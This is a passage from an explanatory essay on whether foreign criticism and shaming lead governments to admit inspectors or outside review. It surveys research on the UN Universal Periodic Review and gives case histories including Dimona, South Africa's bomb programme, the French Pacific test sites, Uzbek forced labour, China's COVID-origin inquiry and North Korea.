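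Schmidt finds that from 2008 to 2020, review made governments more likely to grant amnesties to political opponents and to put their own officials on trial for human rights violations. It made them less likely to set up truth commissions, which investigate past abuses and publish what they find. Review had no detectable effect on the abuses themselves. Schmidt argues that governments under observation do what looks good and avoid what might produce new evidence against them. These responses were strongest where courts did little to restrain the executive, since a leader who need not consult judges can free prisoners at short notice.

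The finding on truth commissions rests on few events, because governments created only 34 of them in the period. Reviewers also hardly ever asked for one. The phrase "truth commission" occurs in six comments from the first two rounds of reviews. The lottery measures the effect of being reviewed in one year instead of another, but not the constant effect of the review system on all states. A government that frees prisoners in the year of its review might otherwise have freed them two years later.

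Still, Schmidt's finding that abuse did not change bears on Hafner-Burton's result. If public scrutiny in itself made governments more brutal, a scheme that exposed every government to it in an order drawn by lot should have revealed some sign of that, and Schmidt found none across a wide range of measures. Hafner-Burton may have found more torture in the year after criticism partly because critics respond to trouble that has already begun, or a polite session in Geneva may be too mild to provoke anyone. Schmidt mentions a possible exception in Equatorial Guinea, where the authorities arrested gay and transgender activists after a review, but the connection is phrased as a question in the title of the State Department document cited as evidence.

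### Friends and rivals

Neither study accounts for which government makes the criticism. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten argued that this matters a great deal. A government expects criticism from its enemies and can dismiss it as hostility. A friendly government has a reason to keep quiet, so its criticism is a credible sign that it cares about the issue and that the relationship may suffer.

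Terman and Voeten studied 41,066 recommendations from the first twenty sessions of the Universal Periodic Review, sorted by how much each asked for. Governments accepted 96 per cent of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for minimal change, 84 per cent of those that encouraged some general effort, and 56 per cent of those that asked for a definite change in behaviour. Terman and Voeten measured friendship between governments by similarity of voting in the UN General Assembly, military alliances, arms sales and aid.

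Friendly states were more likely to speak, but they asked for less. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, 64 states spoke and more than 50 congratulated it on its record. Japan, a donor, called it a model of democracy, and France, the former colonial power, avoided the subject of torture. Less than three years later an uprising drove out Tunisia's president. Friendly comments are common in this forum but rarely include a demand, although Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 cases in which a military ally made a recommendation of the most demanding kind.

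Governments accepted demands more often when friends did make them. A recommendation was about six percentage points more likely to be accepted when the reviewer's voting record was one standard deviation closer to the target's. For the most demanding recommendations, the increase was eight points. Governments also accepted recommendations from their arms suppliers more often. The results for alliances and aid were weaker and depended on the model's specification.

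Terman and Voeten addressed selection by comparing recommendations that asked for similar things on similar subjects, and by allowing for stable features of each critic and each target. A state that accepts almost everything, or a critic that is always tactful, therefore cannot explain the gap. But their method cannot fully rule out that friends make easier requests. Terman and Byun, in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), later found evidence of this. In the same forum, states raise sensitive issues, the ones that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy, with their adversaries, and safer topics with their friends. Terman and Voeten had sorted recommendations into eight broad subjects, and a friend and a rival who both raise justice may ask for quite different things. Part of the six-point gap may reflect what friends ask for rather than the friendship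 itself.

This matters more for inspections than for most human rights issues, because a demand to look inside a weapons laboratory or a prison is among the most sensitive a state can receive. By Terman and Byun's logic, the state's rivals will make that demand loudly, while its friends will prefer to raise other issues.

Governments also do not carry out every recommendation they accept. UPR Info, the non-profit that collects the data, calculated that two and a half years after a review, governments had wholly or partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted, against 19 per cent of those they did not. This gap may overstate the effect of acceptance, because governments presumably accept recommendations they already intend to carry out.

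Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) widens the argument and adds survey experiments. According to the University of Chicago's *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, she argues that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work, and that it can often make abuses worse. The review data support the first claim, since they show that rivals criticise more harshly and that governments accept less of what rivals ask. But a government that declines a rival's recommendation has only kept its existing position. Showing that shaming backfires would require evidence that a government became firmer or that its public rallied to it.

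Public Seminar gives an example of the kind of gesture Terman distrusts. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a resolution to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident. Some people in China proposed giving the American embassy in Beijing an address on "Snowden Street", after Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence files.

North Korea follows the same pattern when it reviews other states. In the Universal Periodic Review between 2008 and 2021, its political closeness to the state under review was the main influence on whether it praised or condemned. People are unlikely to see a North Korean complaint about human rights as impartial, and other governments can discount their rivals' complaints in much the same way.

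### What citizens make of foreign criticism

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers choose at random who reads the criticism. However, these experiments measure opinions rather than decisions.

The most encouraging results come from experiments on national samples of Americans about the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty that relies on social pressure for enforcement. Respondents who learned that foreign countries were shaming the United States became more supportive of compliance. Shaming worked better against a country that had kept part of its promise than against one that had done nothing, though the former could weaken the effect by defending itself skilfully. If opinion about inspections follows the same pattern, a government that offers token access is more exposed to criticism than one that refuses outright, but also better able to defend itself.

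In these experiments, criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, which is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Terman's view. Democrats were more receptive than Republicans. The result for allies suggests that their criticism influences governments more through interests abroad than through voters at home. It does not refute Terman and Voeten, who studied diplomats. A foreign ministry knows which relationships pay for its arms, while an ordinary respondent may not care who is complaining.

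The American respondents live in a democracy with a free press, so evidence from China is more relevant to a holdout that controls its newspapers. *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025) examines whether shaming reduces Chinese citizens' support for a government that defies an international court. Earlier research suggests that it can. Another experiment in China, on American criticism of the country's COVID-19 policies, separated people who would choose to read such criticism from people who would not. Less nationalist people were more likely to choose it. Reading the criticism had no effect on the opinions of those who would choose it, but it increased support for the Chinese government among those who preferred not to read it.

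That evidence suggests that foreign criticism of an authoritarian government fails because people who seek it out have already made up their minds, while people exposed to it against their will side with their government. A government that understands this has a reason to publicise hostile criticism instead of censoring it, much as Cuba's government used American hostility as proof of its courage. However, the experiment tested criticism only from China's main rival, so it doesn't show how Chinese citizens would respond to criticism from a country they liked.

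Foreign publics also react to a government's defiance. *Does defiance work?* used survey experiments to test how Americans respond when Japan and China defy criticism of their human rights records. It found that the response depends on the country's relationship with the United States, and that defiance increased American support for Japan. A friendly government that refuses outside review may therefore lose less support abroad than its critics suppose, which would make it easier for allied leaders to let the matter drop.

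Psychologists and political scientists have not settled whether backlash is common. Schmidt cites survey experiments in which Guess and Coppock found no sign of it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows why it can matter more who criticises a government than how many do. Suppose that admitting inspectors would do a government 6 units of harm, in lost secrets and lost face. Each ally that criticises its refusal does it 5 units of harm. Each rival that does so causes 2 units of harm through bad publicity abroad but brings 3 units of benefit at home, because citizens rally against a hostile power, so the government ends up 1 unit better off. The government admits inspectors when the net harm from refusing exceeds 6 units.

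| Critics | Net cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One ally | 5 | Refuses |
| Two allies | 10 | Opens up |
| Five rivals | 10 − 15 = −5 | Refuses more firmly |
| Two allies and five rivals | 10 − 5 = 5 | Refuses |
| Three allies and five rivals | 15 − 5 = 10 | Opens up |

Adding countries to a coalition can weaken it. Criticism from two allies is enough to make a government give in, but if five rivals join them, the government holds out. Diplomats who seek as many signatures as possible on a resolution may therefore be adding names that help the target.

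The first row explains why allies often stay silent. Criticism from one ally changes nothing, so the first to speak annoys the target government for no result unless a second ally joins it. Two allies may both want inspectors admitted and still wait for each other to speak. Privately agreeing to speak on the same day would solve this problem, while a public campaign by the target's rivals would make it harder to solve.

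The outcome depends on the assumption that citizens reward defiance with 3. If they rewarded it with only 1, each rival would impose a net cost of 1, and seven rivals would succeed where five could not. The Chinese experiment suggests that some citizens rally behind their government when it is criticized, while the American ones found that shaming worked without any special help from allies. Nobody has measured this reward for a government refusing inspectors, and it probably differs between countries.

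### From abuses to inspectors

Nearly all this research measures either how governments treat people or what citizens think. A government's decision to let in outsiders differs from both. Criticism does little to reduce torture, partly because torture often happens in police stations that ministers barely control. But a government can admit an inspector with a signature, much as it can free a prisoner or open a trial, which Schmidt found governments more willing to do when others were watching.

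Inspections also resemble truth commissions, because inspectors may find something damaging. The governments in Schmidt's study made the first kind of gesture but avoided this second kind. An inspection is both, which is another reason to expect only token access.

Nearly every state accepts the Universal Periodic Review, an external review, but this doesn't prove that the pressure to submit to one is strong. Reviewers work from written reports and three and a half hours of speeches, and they don't visit prisons or interview guards. Governments that would turn away a team of investigators can accept this kind of review, and some use it to collect praise from friendly states.

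The experiments are also only indirect evidence about refusals of outside review. They tested criticism of climate policy and the treatment of minorities, on which many people have views, but few voters have thought about whether foreigners should inspect an enrichment plant. Researchers also can't learn much about the effect of ten years of criticism from a single message in a questionnaire.

Statistics like Hafner-Burton's may never be available for inspections. She could follow 145 countries because every country has a human rights record that researchers can score each year. Only a few states refuse any particular kind of inspection, and each refuses for its own reasons.

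## Which governments first refused inspectors and later let them in?

Israel, South Africa, France and Uzbekistan all turned outsiders away and later admitted them, and Israel did so in two separate disputes. Where statistics are lacking, historians can study one government at a time through archives and official reports. Because all four governments eventually gave way, their histories can show how pressure succeeds but not how often it does.

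### Dimona: Kennedy's demand

In late 1960 American officials discovered that Israel was building a nuclear reactor near the desert town of Dimona with French help. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, told parliament it was for research. No treaty obliged Israel to show the reactor to anyone, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist. American scientists toured the site in May 1961 and September 1962, but in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* the historians Cohen and Burr call both tours stage-managed. The second lasted 45 minutes. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, said the Americans had chosen to leave so soon, but the American ambassador denied this.

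A uranium reactor also creates plutonium inside its fuel. To make a bomb from it, a state has to remove the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically in a reprocessing plant. In January 1963 American intelligence analysts estimated that Dimona could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, but had no evidence either way about a reprocessing plant.

In April President John F. Kennedy asked Israel for two visits a year with access to the whole site. The State Department reasoned that the operator of a research reactor would replace the fuel about every two years, while an operator who wanted plutonium for weapons would replace it about every six months. Inspectors who came once a year could therefore miss a load of fuel.

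The letters that followed, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published in full, show Ben-Gurion avoiding the question for weeks. He wrote to Kennedy about a new military union of Egypt, Syria and Iraq, requested a security guarantee, and asked whether the Americans would inspect Egypt too. In late May he accepted more visits like the earlier ones, but asked the Americans to wait until the reactor started up in early 1964. In his next letter, dated 15 June, Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about the country's nuclear work. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, and never explained why. Some senior Israeli politicians believed that Kennedy's pressure had played a major part, while Yitzhak Navon, a close aide, blamed personal and political troubles.

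Kennedy sent almost the same letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, who had been in office for less than ten days. Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer. On 19 August he agreed to a visit late that year and, in principle, to regular visits afterwards, but he did not promise two a year. Kennedy replied as if they had no real disagreement. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson went further and told Eshkol that he had committed to visits every six months, though Eshkol had made no such commitment.

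Eshkol's colleagues disagreed about whether to accept. Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, argued that a sovereign nation did not have to admit inspectors from a country that had played no part in building the reactor. Avraham Harman, the ambassador in Washington, thought Israel should agree because the United States was a valuable friend.

Both governments kept the correspondence secret, so Kennedy was not shaming Israel, and Eshkol could not win popularity by defying him. Eshkol's consent fits Terman and Voeten's finding that governments accept more of what friends ask. But Kennedy also put American support at stake. Israel had no formal alliance with the United States and wanted its protection, and in April Peres had been in Washington to negotiate the purchase of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. The case shows what an ally can obtain by threatening its support, but is weaker evidence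 of what disapproval achieves alone.

### What the American visitors saw

American officials accepted a weak form of review before any team left for Dimona. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, did not want other governments to suspect its regular inspectors of spying, so it proposed sending other experts. One of its officials, Algie Wells, acknowledged that these experts could not check the site's accounts of nuclear material, so their visits would not prove that Israel was keeping the material out of weapons.

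Three American inspectors spent about eleven hours at Israel's Dimona nuclear site on 18 January 1964. Their hosts said high costs had delayed a small pilot plant for reprocessing, and showed them the empty space reserved for it, about 50 feet by 50. Israel was building a six-storey reprocessing plant underground, but the inspectors believed they had seen every significant facility. According to *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021), Prime Minister Levi Eshkol had told senior ministers in September 1963 that he was afraid the Americans would find the underground plant.

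The delay also mattered because parts of a reactor become inaccessible once it is running, which is why Kennedy had wanted a visit in the summer of 1963. The hosts told the 1964 team that the reactor had started only a few weeks earlier, on 26 December 1963. The Israeli Atomic Energy Commission's Hebrew website gives July 1963, which would mean that the reactor was running before Eshkol answered Kennedy.

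In the autumn of 1964 Eshkol asked to postpone the next visit until after the election of November 1965, saying a leak would hurt him politically. American agencies calculated that two years without a visit would give Israel time to make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Johnson insisted on a visit soon but agreed that the following one could wait until after the election.

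The State Department also tried to set rules for the visit, asking for at least two days on site, full access to the reactor and its operating records, independent measurements, and the right to trace any plutonium. Eshkol refused outright, saying that such rules would turn the visit into an inspection and infringe Israel's sovereignty. He said the team had to come as invited guests, and Washington did not insist on the rules.

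The American team that visited in January 1965 had ten hours, on a Saturday. Its Israeli hosts ended the tour in the late afternoon, before the team had been inside every building. The team nevertheless reported that it had seen enough to judge, and that there was "no near-term possibility" of a weapons programme. The State Department used the report to justify the delay Eshkol wanted, though its officials still worried that Israel had concealed a decision to build weapons.

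In 1966 the visitors to Dimona saw a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the last visit, and they urged the intelligence agencies to watch the whole country for a hidden plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) reports that in February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that a reprocessing plant at Dimona was finished or nearly so, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office considered some of this plausible and wanted the next team to look into it. Historians do not know whether the team heard about the allegations. After its visit in April, the team reported that no reprocessing plant existed or was under construction at Dimona. About a month later, in the crisis before the Six-Day War, Israel secretly assembled two or three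 nuclear devices using plutonium from Dimona.

*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) explains that Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They hid the underground plant and disguised other parts of the site to look like parts of a research centre. The best-known detail, a fake control room with misleading instruments, is less certain because it comes from anonymous sources quoted by the journalist Seymour Hersh.

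Cohen and Burr give several reasons why the Americans failed to detect the deception. French officials told them little about what France had supplied. American analysts also assumed that Israel would have to make a new political decision to build a reprocessing plant, and that they would notice. American intelligence had correctly reported in December 1960 that the project included such a plant, but later estimates treated the question as open.

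Cohen and Burr call the failure practically unavoidable, but they also think the rules Eshkol refused might have given the Americans a fighting chance. Israel was reprocessing the reactor's fuel every six months, so independent measurements and honest operating records could have revealed the fuel changes even if the reprocessing plant stayed hidden. Israel might have falsified the records, but the false figures would have had to match the measurements to escape detection.

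Even these visits had some use. In July 1963 the American ambassador in Cairo told Kennedy that past assurances about Dimona had helped calm the Arab governments, while President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt was talking about a pre-emptive attack on the reactor. The assurances rested on a false picture of the site, but they may have made a war less likely.

### Why the visits ended

When the last American team visited Dimona, in July 1969, its Israeli hosts restricted the tour so tightly that the US ambassador asked Prime Minister Meir for another visit, which she did not grant. The team also blamed its own government, concluding that it was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort", according to the National Security Archive's *Americans Visit Dimona*.

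That summer, senior officials in President Richard Nixon's administration were debating whether to make Israel stop short of building a bomb. Israel was waiting for American F-4 Phantom jets, and some officials wanted to threaten to withhold them. Joseph Sisco, the State Department official responsible for the Middle East, had argued in April that half-measures of this kind would be futile and that open pressure would cause a political storm at home. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) recounts that Nixon decided against using the jets. When two officials questioned the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, on 29 July, he cited the Dimona visits, which he said gave Washington a close look at Israel's nuclear work. Israel was using the limited access it had granted to argue against further demands.

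Nixon and Meir met alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of their conversation has surfaced. Later memoranda suggest that Meir promised not to test or announce a weapon, and that Nixon stopped pressing her in return. In February 1970 Rabin told the White House that Israel would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the White House then ended the visits without telling lower-level officials, who were still trying to arrange the next one that June.

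Officials were still asking for a visit in 1970, so they evidently thought one was worth having. This weakens the alternative explanation that the visits were no longer useful because American intelligence by then believed Israel might already have a bomb. The decision came from a president who had less faith in the treaty than his predecessors and who distinguished between friends and enemies on nuclear weapons.

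### South Africa and apartheid

For decades South Africa's government resisted calls from campaigners around the world to end apartheid, the system of racial rule that denied the black majority the vote. It also resisted other governments' demands that it join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept full safeguards, the IAEA's checks on all of a country's nuclear material. South Africa admitted inspectors to a few sites, including a research reactor supplied by the United States, but kept them out of the plant where it enriched uranium for bombs.

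Audie Klotz's *Norms in International Relations* (1995) is the main study of the role of norms in the campaign against apartheid. Klotz argues that governments with valuable trade and strategic ties to South Africa turned against it because the norm of racial equality changed what they took their interests to be. In 1986, for example, the American Congress imposed sanctions over President Ronald Reagan's veto. If Klotz is right, moral pressure helped to produce the sanctions, so the two were not competing causes.

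Klotz explains how other states came to oppose apartheid, but their opposition did not open South Africa's enrichment plant to inspectors. In 1977 the IAEA's Board of Governors gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, and in 1979 the agency's General Conference rejected the credentials of the South African delegates. The United States stopped supplying enriched uranium. South Africa made its own and continued to build bombs.

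American pressure was also less consistent than it looked. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) shows that the United States tried to stop South Africa, Israel and Pakistan from acquiring the bomb, and later tried to prevent further steps such as testing. Or Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes informal deals in which the United States tolerated their nuclear programmes as long as they did not test. These deals gave the governments little reason to admit inspectors, since they could keep their bombs by not testing them.

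F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the programme closed. South Africa dismantled its bombs and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. At least four explanations are plausible:

- The military threat had shrunk. Under an agreement of December 1988 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the region. De Klerk himself later gave this reason.
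- The white minority was negotiating its way out of power, and some observers suspect that it did not want a black government to inherit the bomb. South Africa's destruction of the weapons drawings is consistent with this, but also with an ordinary wish to stop them spreading.
- Sanctions were hurting the economy. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American ones on the very day that South Africa joined the treaty, though the conditions Congress had set for lifting them concerned apartheid.
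- De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and said that the weapons had become an obstacle to its foreign relations.

Condemnation was probably not enough by itself, because South Africa endured decades of it without opening the plant, then joined the treaty within two years of de Klerk taking office. The end of the military threat and the coming change of government best explain why he gave up the bombs. They don't explain why he admitted inspectors, since he could have destroyed the weapons in secret and stayed outside the treaty. Accepting inspection let him prove to the governments that had shunned South Africa that it had disarmed. Moral pressure probably mattered most here, by making that proof valuable.

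The order of events also supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that governments accept inspectors when they have little to hide, since South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it let inspectors in.

### Checking South Africa's past

South Africa signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September 1991. Four days later the IAEA's General Conference asked for a check on whether South Africa's declared inventory was complete. Inspectors can check that an inventory is correct by weighing the uranium a government shows them, but checking that it is complete is harder because they have to establish that the government has no more.

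Inspectors can check a government's declaration by reconstructing an enrichment plant's history. The plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of product, rich in the fissile isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of depleted waste. The uranium-235 that went in must equal the uranium-235 in the product and waste combined. If inspectors know how much went in and can measure the waste, they can calculate how much product the plant must have made and compare it with the declared amount.

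The amount of waste makes this difficult. Suppose a plant has 500 tonnes of waste, and the inspectors' estimate of its average uranium-235 content is wrong by just 0.01 percentage points. The error is 500,000 kg × 0.0001, or 50 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for one simple bomb. Measurements alone therefore cannot show whether a bomb's worth is missing, so the inspectors also need the plant's daily operating records from years earlier.

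*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) gives the agency's account of the inspections. They began in November 1991, and the first round lasted months. Von Baeckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the team depended on the South African authorities for access to closed plants and old operating records.

At this stage the South African government had not admitted building bombs, and the treaty did not require it to. The inspectors grew suspicious when they found a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government had feared that revealing the bombs earlier would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

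De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, twenty months after South Africa had joined the treaty. Von Baeckmann and colleagues say it involved seven devices of a simple gun type, while most other accounts count six complete devices and an unfinished seventh. The agency added nuclear weapons specialists to its team and expanded the team's task to include the former weapons programme. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), South Africa invited the agency to all the sites associated with the programme. The inspectors could not study the weapons drawings, which South Africa said it had destroyed, but they saw far more than any American team had seen at Dimona.

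### France and the Pacific test sites

France tested nuclear weapons at Mururoa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia, from 1966. Pacific governments wanted independent scientists to examine the atolls for radioactive contamination. In the 1980s France let in three small missions, one of them led by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, but limited where they could go and what they could sample. The visits lasted only days, which was too short to judge the underground damage.

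In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac ended France's three-year pause in nuclear testing and announced eight more tests. In response, protesters rioted in Tahiti, consumers in several countries stopped buying French wine, and Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors. The South Pacific Forum, the region's main political body, suspended its formal dialogue with France. Ten of France's fourteen partners in the European Union supported a United Nations resolution deploring nuclear tests, which makes this one of the clearest cases of criticism by friends. Australia also imposed a small economic penalty by excluding the French manufacturer Dassault from a contract for training aircraft.

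Chirac stopped after six tests, in January 1996, saying that France had the data it needed to maintain its weapons by computer simulation. The protests may have led him to cancel the last two tests, but outsiders cannot check whether those tests would have added anything. He had also promised from the start to sign a treaty banning all tests once the series was over. The critics could therefore claim credit for preventing two tests at most, and perhaps some credit for France's decision in August 1995 to support a ban without exceptions for small explosions.

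France asked the IAEA to study the atolls, and an international committee of scientists directed the work. Teams collected their own samples of water, sediment and living things in 1996, but relied largely on French information about the material left underground. In 1998 they reported plutonium in the lagoon sediments but no health risk that required a clean-up. France had limited the study to the present and future state of the atolls, so it did not establish what doses people had received from the atmospheric tests between 1966 and 1974. Polynesian veterans of the test sites, who wanted to know those doses, had reason to see the access as token.

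The visiting scientists had real access for the question they did address. France may have consented because of the protests, but it is equally plausible that it did so because testing had ended and the scientists could no longer interfere with it, or because the government expected the results to support what it had always said.

### Uzbekistan's cotton harvest

Every autumn for decades, Uzbekistan's government sent students, teachers, doctors and schoolchildren to pick cotton for the state. From 2010 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, urged the government to accept a mission of outside observers. The government refused and denied that it used forced labour.

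Human rights groups, unions and investors organised the Cotton Campaign against forced labour in Uzbekistan's cotton harvest, and more than 300 clothing brands and retailers eventually pledged not to use Uzbek cotton. In December 2011 the European Parliament refused to approve a textile trade agreement until observers from the International Labour Organization (ILO) had access. In June 2013 the American government gave Uzbekistan its lowest grade for action against human trafficking. ILO monitors observed the harvest for the first time that autumn.

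This access was only a token check on forced labour as a whole, because the monitors' mandate covered only child labour and Uzbek officials travelled with them. By then the government had withdrawn most younger children from the fields and was relying more on older students and public employees. Hafner-Burton described a similar pattern, in which governments make a visible reform but continue the abuse in another form.

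Monitoring became stricter in stages. In 2015 the ILO began checking for forced labour by adults under an agreement with the World Bank, which could suspend its loans to Uzbek farming if the monitors found any. Activists complained that the monitors were too mild, and police repeatedly detained the activist Elena Urlaeva while she was documenting the harvest. President Islam Karimov died in 2016, and in 2017 his successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, ordered students, teachers and medical staff out of the fields. ILO teams later interviewed pickers without warning and without officials present, and local activists joined the monitoring. In March 2022 the ILO reported that systematic forced labour had ended, and the Cotton Campaign called off the boycott.

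The boycott may not have been the main cause of the changes. Uzbekistan had sold its raw cotton to Asian spinning mills for years despite the pledge, and the largest changes came only after Karimov's death. But Mirziyoyev wanted the country to make and export clothes, and Western brands were the obvious customers, so the boycott probably influenced him more than Karimov, who could manage without them.

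### Israel and the Universal Periodic Review

In March 2012 the Human Rights Council decided to investigate the effects of Israeli settlements on the rights of Palestinians. Israel broke off contact with the Council, and on 29 January 2013 it became the first state to miss its Universal Periodic Review. The Council postponed the review until later that year and asked its president to persuade the government to return, but did not condemn Israel.

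Israel's allies did most of the persuading. The United States urged it to attend, and Israeli newspapers reported a warning from Germany's foreign minister that it would suffer diplomatically if it stayed away. These governments valued a forum in which every state took a turn being reviewed, and feared that governments with far worse records might use Israel's absence as a precedent. They also offered incentives, as Israel wanted to join the group of Western states in Geneva, where countries coordinate their positions, and wanted its allies to stay out of the Council's permanent agenda item on Israel and the Palestinian territories.

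Israel attended its review on 29 October 2013, nine months late, and joined the Western group soon afterwards. The same governments applied pressure and offered inducements at the same time, so nobody can say which led Israel to attend. Attending was a small concession because the review involves no visits, and in 2014 Israel refused entry to investigators the Council appointed to examine the war in Gaza.

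### The five cases compared

South Africa and Uzbekistan opened up the most, and both had a new leader and faced heavy economic pressure. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a new leader from that of economic pressure. France and South Africa had less to protect when the reviewers arrived because they had already stopped the activity under review. Israel was still building its bomb when it admitted the Americans, and it gave them the most misleading access. The table applies the scale, which runs from no access to real access followed by action.

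| Case | Time taken | Access in the end | Economic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | Nine months from Kennedy's request to the first visit | Token | None imposed; Kennedy threatened American support, and Nixon declined to withhold jets |
| South Africa | 23 years from the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accession | Real; the government had already dismantled the bombs | Extensive, mostly over apartheid |
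| French test sites | 30 years from the first test to the IAEA's sampling | Token in the 1980s; real from 1996 for the state of the atolls | Consumer boycotts and one lost contract |
| Uzbek cotton | Three years from the ILO's call for a mission to the first monitors | Token in 2013; later real, followed by action | Brand boycott, a blocked trade agreement and conditions on loans |
| Israel's Universal Periodic Review | Nine months | The usual review, which is token as a check on conduct | None |

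## Which governments held out, and did they still show restraint?

Some governments have kept refusing outside review despite years of criticism. China still withholds records on the origin of COVID-19, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty without showing inspectors two suspected waste sites, and the United States has twice skipped its own human rights review. But a government can refuse outside review and still follow a norm. The United States and China have not ratified the treaty that bans nuclear tests, but neither has carried out a confirmed test for about thirty years.

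### China and the origin of COVID-19

In April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry into how the coronavirus began. Scott Morrison, the prime minister, suggested that international health investigators needed powers like those of weapons inspectors. China's ambassador responded by telling an Australian newspaper that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. Over the next year it restricted coal, timber, lobsters and cotton, and imposed duties of up to 218 per cent on wine.

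Chinese officials described these as ordinary trade measures, and the barley investigation had begun in 2018, before Australia called for an inquiry. But in November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances that included the call, along with older disputes such as Australia's ban on the telecommunications company Huawei. China had used economic penalties against its critic. Australia did not withdraw its call, and its barley and coal exporters found other buyers, but any government thinking of making the same demand alone could see that it might face similar penalties. China lifted the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024.

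A milder request from many countries won China's support. In May 2020 more than 130 governments sponsored a resolution at the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), asking the WHO to help find the animal source of the COVID-19 virus. The text did not single out China or mention laboratories.

China admitted a team of international experts to Wuhan in January 2021 but gave them only token access, at least on the question of a laboratory accident. They stayed about four weeks, two of them in quarantine, and worked with an equal number of Chinese scientists, who had done most of the underlying research. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said that Chinese officials refused to hand over raw data on 174 early patients and supplied a summary instead. The joint report of March 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led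 the international experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the possibility only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had not examined the laboratory question thoroughly enough.

In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China's vice-minister of health, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan, saying it showed arrogance towards science. WHO then appointed an advisory group of 27 experts, who had to work with the information that governments chose to send them.

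The group published its findings in June 2025 as WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). Most available published evidence supported an animal source, but the group could not say when, where or how the virus first infected people. It also could not rule out a laboratory accident, as CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported. According to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), WHO still wants China to provide hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. When WHO (2025) announced the findings, it again appealed to China and any other country with relevant information to share it.

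The refusal is weak evidence of a laboratory accident, although people who suspect one often treat it as a sign of guilt. Either a laboratory accident or an origin in the animal trade would embarrass the government, and China has also been slow to release data that point to the animal trade. In early 2023 Chinese scientists briefly posted genetic sequences from swabs taken three years earlier at the Huanan market in Wuhan. Foreign researchers found material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some of the samples.

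The loudest demands came from the United States and its allies, which did not help, because the data on rival critics suggest that a government can easily dismiss a rival's demands as hostile. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a laboratory leak in Wuhan. The same month the Chinese government said in a paper that it had shared what it knew and that the search should move to the United States.

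### North Korea and the plutonium clock

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon and sent the dust to laboratories abroad, where analysts could tell when the separation had taken place.

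Plutonium from a reactor contains plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any americium in a sample has built up since then. After one year, just under 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium, and after three years about 13.5 per cent. The dust from Yongbyon gave several dates between 1989 and 1991, which did not fit a single reprocessing operation. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like disguised stores of reprocessing waste. The waste could have been used to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made.

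In February 1993 the IAEA's director-general, Hans Blix, asked North Korea for a special inspection, one that goes beyond the places a government has declared. North Korea said the sites he wanted inspected were military. On 12 March it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal, citing the inspection demand and a joint American and South Korean military exercise. The United Nations Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and China, North Korea's ally, abstained instead of using its veto. After talks with American diplomats, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

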